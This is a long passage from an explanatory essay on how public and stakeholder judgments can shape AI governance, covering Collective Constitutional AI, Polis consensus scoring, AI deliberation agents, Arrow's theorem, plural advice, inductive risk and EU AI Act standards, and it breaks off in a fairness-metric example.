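In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but cannot reply to them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The organisers removed irrelevant or hateful statements, merged duplicates, kept the statements with broad support across opinion groups and reworded them as principles for training a model. According to Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the resulting model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

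The organisers measured broad support with a score that Polis calls group-informed consensus. The software first sorts participants into opinion groups, putting people who vote alike together. For each statement it then estimates the share of each group that agrees, and multiplies the shares:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where *p*₁ is the share in the first group, and so on for all *n* groups. To stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme share, Polis adds one to the number of agreeing votes and two to the number of votes cast. One agreeing vote out of one then counts as 2/3, and 900 out of 1,000 still counts as almost exactly 90%.

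Suppose there are two opinion groups, and A is three times as large as B:

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Pooled vote | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 100% | 40% | 85% | 0.40 |

A pooled vote ranks statement 1 above statement 2 because most voters belong to A. The score reverses that order because B's low support for statement 1 cuts the product sharply, however small B is. Unlike a head count, the score protects minorities, but it doesn't give them a veto, since statement 3 outranks statement 2 even though fewer than half of B agree with statement 3.

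The score also falls as the number of groups grows. A statement that 70% of every group supports scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four, so scores from different consultations aren't comparable. Because the score measures agreement, it is much better for learning what people want from a chatbot than for checking whether a welfare test keeps wrong flags below 2%, where every opinion group could agree and be wrong.

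Landemore wants to go much further. She thinks assemblies in as many countries as possible would be the best way to decide what AI is for, but that they may take too long. She proposes that AI models first consult people worldwide through the companies' chatbots, which already have hundreds of millions of users. Online deliberations, then national and global assemblies, would correct the resulting draft as time allowed. She concedes that the models are not neutral summarisers. *The Economist* compared 25 of them with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that their values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

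### AI agents that deliberate for people

A consultation can reach millions because nobody in it deliberates, and an assembly can deliberate because it is small. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to have both, by giving each person an AI agent that argues on their behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, and analysed the answers of 746. Each participant divided a budget among four priorities on some AI topic. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Everyone went through three processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

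- In direct discussion, the participant argued in person with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them among the other agents.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a satisfaction questionnaire, the representative closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a questionnaire about the fairness of the procedure, it closed 82%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

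These ratings describe how the process felt and do not show that the agents produced better budgets. The researchers acknowledge that so simple a task makes changes in the group's decisions hard to detect. No participant deliberated with another human, and when the researchers asked people to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly. Participants also revised their own budgets slightly less with a representative, by an average of 13.9 percentage points against 15.4 in direct discussion. This matters to people who value assemblies as a way for members to learn from one another.

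In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among simulated people to study what gives an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one each simulated person had wanted. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the two budgets overlapped by 90 points out of 100. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they stated their preferences as numbers, and when they spoke later. Claude Opus 5 was more influential than the other four models, and Mistral Large was less influential. Whether an agent used structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

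If everyone has such an agent, people who know how to instruct it will get more of what they want, and people who can afford a better model may too. Four-fifths of the participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. It would be easy to limit message length but much harder to define a limit on stubbornness.

In an earlier trial, Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies in ordinary prose. The agents agreed so quickly that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the text. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a choice, whereas a paragraph, like a vaguely worded standard, can accommodate everyone.

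### Can lay judges tell good experts from bad?

The main objection to citizen judgment is that people who don't understand a subject can't tell which expert to believe and will tend to go by titles and confidence. Blok accepts much of this. He expects panels to judge experts partly by their employer, discipline, communication skills and manner, and treats this as a condition of the method. In the 2003 conference, the environmental sociologist used the stage most effectively, and some of her points appeared almost word for word in the citizens' report.

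Experiments with mock juries give the objection some support. In 1996, the psychologists Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed people a videotaped trial and varied the credentials of a scientific witness and the difficulty of the testimony. Better credentials made the witness more persuasive only when the testimony was hard to follow, as much of the testimony about AI systems would be.

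A larger panel isn't necessarily more accurate. The jury theorem assumes that members err independently, but panel members all hear the same witnesses, and one charming but mistaken expert can mislead most of them at once.

The Danish panel did notice important problems. The economists disagreed about the discount rate, so the panel asked for an agreed rate to stop analysts from manipulating results by picking their own. It also thought the economists' view of people was too narrowly rational and wanted experts from other fields to check their work. The panel could spot these problems without mastering the economics because the experts exposed one another's weak points. The AI & Democracy Foundation claims more broadly that randomly chosen groups have a record of good decisions even in highly technical fields, and cites the panels run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body.

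The alternatives to a citizen panel are not much better at spotting expertise. Martini and Sprenger report that professionals often misjudge which of their colleagues are most expert, and about three-quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies misjudged their own uncertainty. Neither a lay panel nor a committee of regulators would discover that second problem by listening to the experts.

If every witness shares an error, cross-examination can't reveal it to the panel, so the choice of witnesses matters a great deal, and the absence of ecological economists in 2003 was a gap. Even when witnesses disagree, a panel may learn only that the answer is uncertain. Suppose one researcher tells the welfare panel that systems passing the test wrongly flag 1.5% of honest claimants and another says 4%. Forty residents probably can't work out who is right, but they can recommend that the city run a pilot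 and count the wrong flags before it adopts the test.

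## Keeping the judgments apart and reporting the disagreement

A citizen panel hears every group but usually ends by recommending one course of action. People who favor keeping the judgments apart think advisers should often stop before that point. When nobody can put the groups' judgments on a common scale, a single verdict depends on somebody's decision about how much each group should count, and readers can't see that decision. On this view, the welfare committee should tell the alderman what researchers, claimants and vendors each concluded and why. The alderman, who answers to the city council, then makes the choice openly.

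### Arrow's theorem

The formal support for this view is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a regulator asks the other three groups to rank three ways of controlling AI systems that flag welfare claims: self-assessment, in which vendors test their own systems; an audit, in which an outside firm tests them; and a moratorium, which bans their use for now.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
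|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Self-assessment | Audit | Moratorium |
| Researchers | Audit | Moratorium | Self-assessment |
| Communities | Moratorium | Self-assessment | Audit |

The communities put the audit last because they expect vendors to choose the auditor and then use the certificate to fend off complaints.

Each ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Industry and communities prefer self-assessment to an audit, industry and researchers prefer an audit to a moratorium, and researchers and communities prefer a moratorium to self-assessment. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome, because if the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins.

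Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions, which amount to the following:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any coherent rankings the voters submit.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
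- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

With at least three options and at least two voters, whether people or whole groups, no procedure meets all five conditions. List and Pettit's theorem about connected claims, which underlies the discursive dilemma, is a similar result for judgments.

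The conflict is easy to prove for procedures that also count the groups equally and treat the options alike. Every pair of options in the table splits the groups two to one, so such a procedure must follow the majority on every pair, follow the minority on every pair, or call every pair a tie. Following the majority produces the cycle, and following the minority reverses it.

A fourth option, the same self-assessment on an outdated form, rules out ties. Every group ranks it directly below ordinary self-assessment. Industry and communities prefer either version to an audit, so the procedure ties both versions with the audit. The two versions must then tie with each other, although every group prefers the ordinary one. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it doesn't assume that the procedure counts voters equally or treats options alike.

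The Borda count meets four of the conditions by giving up the fifth. It gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. The three original options tie with three points each. When the outdated form is added, self-assessment gets six points, the moratorium five, the audit four and the outdated form three. Self-assessment now wins, although no group has changed its ranking of the original options. Vendors who understood the Borda count would therefore have a reason to propose the outdated form.

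Both problems occur in real rankings of AI models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and speed as voters that rank language models on 57 academic subjects. They found majority cycles in 51 subjects. When they averaged the rankings, adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 subjects.

### What a common scale would add

Arrow's voters rank the options without indicating how strongly they prefer one to another. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces the same doubt to the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

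Sen showed that if a committee drops that assumption and can compare how well off different people are, or how much each gains from a change, it can use consistent procedures that don't make anyone a dictator. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives the example of John Rawls's maximin rule, which favours whoever is worst off. Utilitarians choose the option with the highest total welfare.

Suppose the regulator can score how each group would fare, from 0 to 10, and a point means the same for everyone:

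| | Self-assessment | Audit | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Researchers | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Communities | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 | 4 |

These scores reproduce the three rankings, and the cycle no longer prevents a decision. Choosing the option with the highest total score selects the audit, while maximin selects the moratorium. The regulator still has to choose between the two rules, but can defend either one.

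Now suppose a point for the communities is worth twice as much as a point for anyone else, because a stopped payment matters more to a poor household than a lost contract does to a vendor. Their scores become 6, 4 and 14. The totals become 21, 21 and 24, so the moratorium wins. The lowest scores become 5, 4 and 4, so self-assessment now wins under maximin. No group's ranking has changed, yet each option wins under some combination of rule and scale. An adviser who reports only the winner hides the choice of rule and the choice of scale, and no evidence in the report can settle either.

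Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, found that even with a good scale, procedures based on comparing people's welfare must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

Without a common scale, the committee can still use comparisons on which every group agrees. Every group ranks the outdated form below ordinary self-assessment, so the committee can drop the outdated form. The same test removes none of the three original options, because the groups disagree about which is better in every pair. Sen points out that this kind of comparison, which economists relied on heavily from the 1940s, can't address how gains and losses are distributed among people.

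The committee could also publish an incomplete ranking, which places one option above another only if every group does. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) shows that Arrow's theorem does not apply when rankings may leave some options uncompared. But the dictatorship result holds again if every ranking must have a clear top or a clear bottom option. A committee can avoid Arrow's result by reporting only what the groups agree on, as those who favor keeping the judgments apart recommend, but then it often can't name a winner.

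### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, made the practical case for reporting disagreement in *Keep it complex* (2010), an essay in *Nature*. He had studied and served on official advisory bodies, and thought they were wrong to aim for one definitive interpretation of uncertain evidence.

His main example is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, but results differed across the studies by many orders of magnitude, and their overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Ministers who read different studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each thinking the science had settled the question.

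Stirling distinguishes four kinds of incomplete knowledge. With risk, experts can measure the probabilities, as they can for road accidents or familiar diseases. With uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but can't measure the probabilities. With ambiguity, people disagree about which options, outcomes or harms matter, and with ignorance, nobody has thought of some of the possibilities. He accepts probability estimates for risk but thinks officials misuse them for the other three.

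For the welfare test, a pilot can measure the share of honest claimants whom a system wrongly flags. But the committee can't use more data on error rates to decide whether to ask if the system is worse than current practice or if it is safe. If the systems now in use wrongly flag 8%, a test with a 2% limit looks good to someone who asks the first question and may look bad to someone who asks the second.

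Stirling wants advice that is plural, setting out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, and conditional, stating the assumptions and values behind each one. The welfare committee might report that the test protects honest claimants if a wrong flag leads only to a phone call, but not if the city stops payments while it investigates. The alderman would then know that the advice depends on how the city responds to a flag, which the city controls.

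The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its members' differing recommendations on interest rates and the reasons for them. It still sets the rate by vote, so publishing disagreement doesn't have to prevent a decision. But its members are all specialists answering the same question, so their disagreement is easier to report than one between vendors and claimants.

Politicians often prefer a single answer. *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude* (Stirling, 2012) quotes a European research commissioner on chemicals and the British prime minister Tony Blair on genetically modified crops, both of whom promised decisions based on "sound science".

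### Mapping the disagreement

Multicriteria mapping is one method for producing such advice. An interviewer asks each participant to assess the same options and lets them add their own. Participants choose their own criteria, weight them, and score each option under favourable and unfavourable assumptions. The analyst calculates a ranking for each participant and shows how it changes with the assumptions, but does not average the rankings across participants.

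Suppose a claimants' representative gives a weight of 80% to protecting honest claimants and 20% to quick payment, and scores the options out of ten:

| | Protection | Quick payment | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Moratorium | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Audit, if vendors choose the auditor | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Audit, if the city chooses the auditor | 8 | 5 | 7.4 |

The representative ranks the audit last if vendors choose the auditor, as the communities did in the cycle, but first if the city does. Researchers also rank it first, so if the city chooses and the other communities agree with the representative, two of the three groups prefer the audit to each alternative and the cycle disappears, whatever industry thinks. A committee that had asked only for rankings would not have learned that the deadlock depended on who chooses the auditor.

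In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues used the method to study how leading science advisers in Britain assessed GM crops. The work attracted the attention of senior officials partly because Unilever, a consumer goods company, paid for it. Several civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. But when the team eventually presented them to Mo Mowlam, the responsible cabinet minister, she immediately saw the value of having the different perspectives laid out for a range of options. Stirling concluded that the people around the decision maker were the obstacle. One minister's reaction, reported by the person who developed the approach, is slight evidence. It shows that a minister could use the results, but not that they led to a better policy.

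A government review of GM science in 2003 also reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and observers described it as neither a red nor a green light for the technology. Stirling, who sat on the panel, says that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to win. But the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career. By 2010 nobody had repeated this kind of review.

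Participants' freedom to add options matters because organisers can otherwise settle the question by leaving options out. *Democratizing agri-biotechnology?* (Levidow, 2009) describes a German assessment of herbicide-resistant GM crops in the early 1990s, funded by a ministry that was promoting biotechnology. About fifty supporters, opponents, regulators and others took part. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. The coordinator acknowledged that the procedure put participants under "massive pressure" to accept a consensus or justify their dissent. The environmental groups withdrew before the conclusions were reported.

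Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis, which Cathy Macharis and her colleagues in Brussels developed for transport planning, keeps the groups' judgments separate. Each group has its own criteria and weights, analysts estimate how the options perform, and the result is one ranking of the options per group. Renn's procedure, by contrast, merges the groups' criteria into one list for citizens to weigh.

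In Renn's welfare example, weights that favoured protection put the strict test ahead by 6.8 to 6.0. Suppose claimants hold those weights, while vendors give cost 60% and the other two criteria 20% each. The vendors then prefer the lax test by 6.8 to 4.4. Averaging the two groups' scores would put the lax test ahead by 6.4 to 5.6, but this assumes that a point means the same to both groups. Reporting the scores separately shows that claimants prefer the strict test and vendors prefer the lax one.

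The multiple evidence base approach applies the principle to whole bodies of knowledge. It has informed the work of IPBES, a UN-backed panel that assesses the state of biodiversity. Scientists validate their findings by their own procedures, such as peer review, and indigenous and local communities validate their knowledge by theirs, such as consulting elders or experienced hunters. Neither has to meet the other's standards. Assessors then set the results side by side and look for agreement, conflict, and gaps in one that the other can fill.

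For the welfare test, researchers would check the error rates, and claimants' organisations would check accounts of what happens after a wrong flag. This keeps claimants' testimony from being dismissed merely because it isn't a controlled study. It works less well if the two groups disagree about something that can be counted, such as how many payments the city stopped last year, in which case the city should count them.

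### The right to contest a decision

Publishing disagreement achieves little if nobody can act on it. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that people outside an AI company need ways to collectively challenge its decisions. They think votes and polls can overlook harm that falls mainly on a small group, while deliberation that aims at consensus can hide that it has excluded someone.

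Cohen and Suzor name three requirements. People must be able to organise, because individuals rarely have the time, money or technical knowledge to challenge a company alone. Several bodies must hold power and be able to check one another. Challengers also need information that doesn't come only from the organisation they are challenging, for example through access to audits.

One of their proposals is to let members of standards bodies publish dissenting opinions. In the earlier ten-country example, published dissents would have shown that the claimants were opposed, which the abstentions hid.

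They cite Robodebt, the Australian government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. People exposed its errors through complaints to the department, social media campaigns, press coverage that began with a whistle-blower, and a class action. An ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission also investigated. No single channel was enough, which supports their case for having many. But welfare recipients had to fight the scheme after it had already harmed them. A report setting out their objections in advance might have given officials a reason to stop.

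Cohen and Suzor also want decision-makers to explain their decisions. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, it gave no clear and persuasive reasons, so the decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. Pressure from investors and staff soon led to his return. A public official who receives three conflicting judgments could likewise be required to explain in writing why two of them did not prevail.

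### Somebody still has to decide

One objection to this approach is that it hands the problem to someone else. The alderman who receives the three rankings faces the same cycle as the committee, probably with less time and less knowledge. Defenders accept this because they want the choice to fall to someone the public can hold responsible, but that does little to help an alderman who sincerely wants advice.

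The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Using Science to Address Inaction, Not Just Uncertainty* complains that scientists who stress the imperfections of their advice don't tell anyone what to do, and that they compete with people who claim to be certain. In AI governance, vendors who confidently promise a safe system may be more persuasive than a committee that offers three interpretations.

Conditional advice can answer part of this. Stirling suggests that experts show which option has the best possible outcome, which has the best worst outcome, and which would leave the least to regret. Suppose the claimants' representative in the mapping example doesn't know who will choose the auditor. An audit has the best possible outcome, scoring 7.4 if the city chooses, but it scores only 1.8 if vendors choose. A moratorium scores 6.8 either way, so it has the best worst outcome. It also leaves the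 least to regret, because it could turn out at most 0.6 points worse than the audit, while the audit could turn out 5 points worse than the moratorium. This advice is definite and requires no comparison between the claimants' points and anyone else's.

Critics also fear that a list of views lets officials pick the one they like. An alderman who wants to save money could cite the industry ranking and call the decision evidence-based. Stirling replies that definitive advice is easier to manipulate, and that plural advice, though not immune, makes political pressure more visible. The cycle partly supports his view. Whichever option the alderman chooses, two groups prefer the same alternative, and anyone who has read the report can ask why the alderman rejected it. If the committee had run two rounds of voting in a convenient order, the alderman could have claimed majority support. But this protection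 depends on someone reading the report and having the power to object, which is why Cohen and Suzor's requirements matter.

A list can also make weak and strong evidence look equal. The coordinator of the German assessment argued that anyone who claims scientific support in public must let scientific evidence decide the empirical questions. If a good pilot shows that a system wrongly flags 6% of honest claimants, the committee shouldn't present the vendor's figure of 1% as equally well supported.

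### Which condition to relax

Social choice theorists reply instead that Arrow's theorem rules out only meeting all its conditions at once, and that many procedures meet most of them. Sen describes possibility and impossibility as close neighbours, because once theorists have added enough conditions to leave only one procedure, one more could leave none.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, recommend relaxing the independence condition when voters submit only rankings. That allows many procedures, and they illustrate how much the choice among them matters with 23 voters and three options:

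| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In pairwise majority votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked pairs method resolves this cycle by overturning the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. All three rules are reasonable, but each produces a different winner. This supports both sides of the argument, because a committee can aggregate without a dictator, but someone has to choose the rule, preferably before anyone knows whom it will favour.

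Gordienko and colleagues would instead relax unrestricted domain, the requirement that a procedure work for every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting produces no cycle if the options can be placed on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. List made a similar point about judgments. In the AI rankings, 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested (about 41%) fitted this pattern in all 57 subjects.

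The three groups' rankings don't fit any such line. If the options run from self-assessment through audit to moratorium, the communities prefer both ends to the middle, and each of the other possible orders has the same problem with another group. Once the communities trust the auditor and rank the audit first, the moratorium second and self-assessment last, all three rankings fit that order. A committee could therefore check the rankings it receives, use majority voting if they fit, and report the disagreement if they don't. Gordienko and colleagues defend the restriction for measures that behave predictably, but people's preferences may be less orderly.

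*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that AI companies already combine conflicting judgments in this way, often without meaning to. In a common training method, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the standard version of this method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. An answer's score depends on how often a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival, so the method tends to favour inoffensive answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

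Near-copies of an answer can also change the method's result, just as self-assessment gained from the outdated form. Because people only say which answer they prefer, the data can look the same whether they are indifferent or split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons can reveal the difference under some conditions.

They discuss using a lottery when majority preferences form a cycle. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, on average, no other lottery would beat it in a majority comparison. With the three groups' rankings, each option gets a one-third chance, so the result shows the disagreement. This suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, because it can vary its answers. But a city has to make a single decision about its welfare system, and residents are unlikely to accept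 a moratorium that depends on a draw.

Numerical limits are easier, because people often have a favourite figure and like other figures less the further they are from it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest using the median to set the thresholds that an AI system must meet. If communities want a limit of 1% on wrong flags, researchers 2% and industry 5%, the median is 2%. If industry exaggerates and asks for 10%, the median stays at 2%, while the average rises from 2.7% to 4.3%. Using the median also doesn't require a common scale for how strong each group's preferences are.

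The median depends on who counts as a group. If software vendors and cloud providers each get a vote and both ask for 5%, the four figures are 1%, 2%, 5% and 5%, and the usual median rises to 3.5%. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages, and think the public should set those weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

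## Whether questions of fact can be separated from questions of value

A limit on wrong flags rests partly on evidence about what systems can achieve and partly on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. The five views disagree about whether a committee can separate the two. Dividing requires the separation, most clearly in Renn's procedure, where experts rate the options and citizens decide how much each criterion matters. Weighting assumes that the question is factual from the start, because a record of being right is relevant only if the question has a right answer. Supporters of citizen judgment and of keeping apart doubt that anyone can separate facts from values cleanly. Balancing does not require a position on this, because groups can accept the same text for different reasons.

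EU law treats questions of fact as separable from questions of value. According to *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the EU's model for product laws reserves political and legal decisions for EU institutions and leaves only technical ones to standards bodies.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

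In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to the steps before the conclusion. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide malignant risks unnecessary regulation, and calling it benign risks leaving people exposed. Either choice affects the data from which researchers later draw conclusions.

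In Douglas's account, values can help to settle how much evidence is enough, but they can't stand in for evidence. For example, a vendor may argue that the committee should not insist on near-certainty because rejecting a safe system would be expensive, but that expense is not evidence that the system is safe.

### How sure a committee has to be

Suppose the welfare committee must certify or reject a fraud-detection system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, C1 the loss from certifying an unsafe system and C2 the loss from rejecting a safe one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Certifying then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C1, and rejecting has an expected loss of *p* × C2. Certifying is better when

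(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2,

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose experts put the chance that a system is safe at 80%. If certifying an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the committee should certify only if that chance is above 90%, so it should reject this system. Counting the rejection of a safe system as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.8 for certifying and 0.8 for rejecting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50% and the committee should certify on the same evidence, because the expected loss is 0.2 for certifying and 0.8 for rejecting.

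The weighting view assumes that certifying an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one are equally bad, because the best weights for votes maximise the chance of being right. In the earlier committee of three, suppose Anna (right 90% of the time) thinks a system is safe, while Bram (70%) and Chris (60%) think it is not. Anna's weight exceeds theirs combined, so the committee certifies. But if safe and unsafe were equally likely at the outset, the three opinions together make the chance of safety only 72%. If certifying an unsafe system (loss C1) is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one (loss C2), the committee should reject. It can allow for this by certifying only when the weights in favour exceed those against by more than ln(C1/C2), but it cannot get C1 or C2 from the experts' records.

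### Leaving the losses to someone else

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let whoever makes the decision judge how bad each possible error would be. In the example, the researchers would report only the 80% probability.

The reply largely succeeds. At 80%, the two options are equally good when C1 is four times C2, so the alderman only has to decide whether certifying an unsafe system would be more than four times as bad as rejecting a safe one. That is easier than putting a figure on either loss, and she can defend her answer in public without knowing any statistics.

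Jeffrey's proposal also removes a value judgment from routine statistics. Suppose a pilot runs a system on 500 claimants who have committed no fraud and wrongly flags five of them, or 1%. If the true rate were 2%, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. A researcher who follows the usual 5% convention will say the pilot has not shown the rate to be below 2%, and one who uses a 10% convention will say it has. Jeffrey would have both report the probability that the rate is below 2%, which would be 94% for an analyst who treated every rate as equally likely beforehand.

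Douglas's point about the slides is harder to answer. Suppose the system in fact flagged eleven of the 500, but the analyst used a definition like Amsterdam's and did not count six of them as wrong flags because they had made a paperwork error. Counting those six lowers the chance that the rate is below 2% from 94% to 30%. The committee would certify in the first case and reject in the second, whether it thinks the losses are equal or nine to one. Even T, the most plainly factual claim before the committee, depends on deciding which flags are wrong.

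Here it would be enough for the analyst to publish both figures and say what each assumes, as Stirling recommends. But a study with ten such choices, each with two defensible answers, has 1,024 versions, and somebody must judge which ones matter to the reader. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 94% means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 94%. Gregor Betz replied in 2013 that scientists can hedge their statements until no reasonable person would doubt them. That is true, but the hedged statement may be too vague to compare with a threshold. An alderman who needs to know whether the figure exceeds 90% can do little with "between 30% and 94%".

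Errors in reported probabilities can also change the decision. If an expert assigns 95% to claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time, an alderman with a threshold of 90% will certify a system that she should reject. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works better with experts whose calibration has been tested, as in Cooke's method.

With a reliable probability, the committee still has to judge the ratio of C1 to C2. Claimants bear most of C1, while the city and the vendor bear most of C2, and the committee has no common scale for comparing the two. Claimants who think the ratio is nine to one and vendors who think it is one to one can agree on the 80% probability and still disagree about the system.

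### Two meanings of "risk"

The European Commission faced this problem in practice when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act's quality management rules. Those rules require organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, or market them under their own name, to have documented procedures for design, testing, monitoring and fixing faults. The standard already covered similar topics, but the Commission found "foundational differences" in the overall objective of the two management systems and in the concept of risk.

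ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. An organisation judges it largely against its own objectives, though the standard also calls for an assessment of consequences for individuals and society. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft of the European replacement, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes injury to health and interference with fundamental rights. Under the draft, severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, it depends on factors such as how many people are affected, whether they include children and whether anyone can undo the harm.

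If a vendor's system wrongly stops payments to 200 households and none of them sues, the risk to the vendor's commercial aims may be small even though the harm to the households is large. The vendor and a claimants' adviser could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the system is high-risk. The Commission's account is brief and gives the different objectives as a second reason, so the word "risk" may not have been decisive by itself. But experts in a working group could not have settled the matter by collecting more data.

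CEN and CENELEC announced the finished European standard in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) at the end of July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, which made it the first to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft that covers the same kinds of harm, leaves the remaining value judgments to providers. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A vendor could write "no more than 5% of honest claimants wrongly flagged", and an auditor could check it. The criterion would be objective in that anyone could measure it, but the vendor would still have chosen the 5%. A vendor loses a sale if it holds back a safe system and bears little of the harm if it releases an unsafe one, so it has an incentive to certify on weaker evidence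 than claimants would want.

An annex to the 2025 draft on quality management advised providers to consult people whom a system might affect, or organisations that could represent them, on subjects that could include the criteria for acceptable risk. The annex was only guidance, and a provider could consult claimants about the 5% and then keep it.

### Turning fairness into a test

The AI Act also requires providers to examine their data for bias and to take steps against it. The European standard that should explain how, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The drafting committee circulated a working version in March 2026 for five weeks of comment, and the European Trade Union Confederation proposed further guidance on reducing bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. A public consultation on the draft began in October. Napolitano (2026) argues in *Under the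 EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that whatever interpretation of fairness the standard adopts will in practice determine what counts as compliance.

Measuring a gap between groups is a routine statistical task, but there are several gaps to measure, and closing one can open another. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for welfare, and 100 applications from A and 200 from B are fraudulent. In both groups, a system catches 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

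| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications caught | 80 | 160 |
| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 20% |

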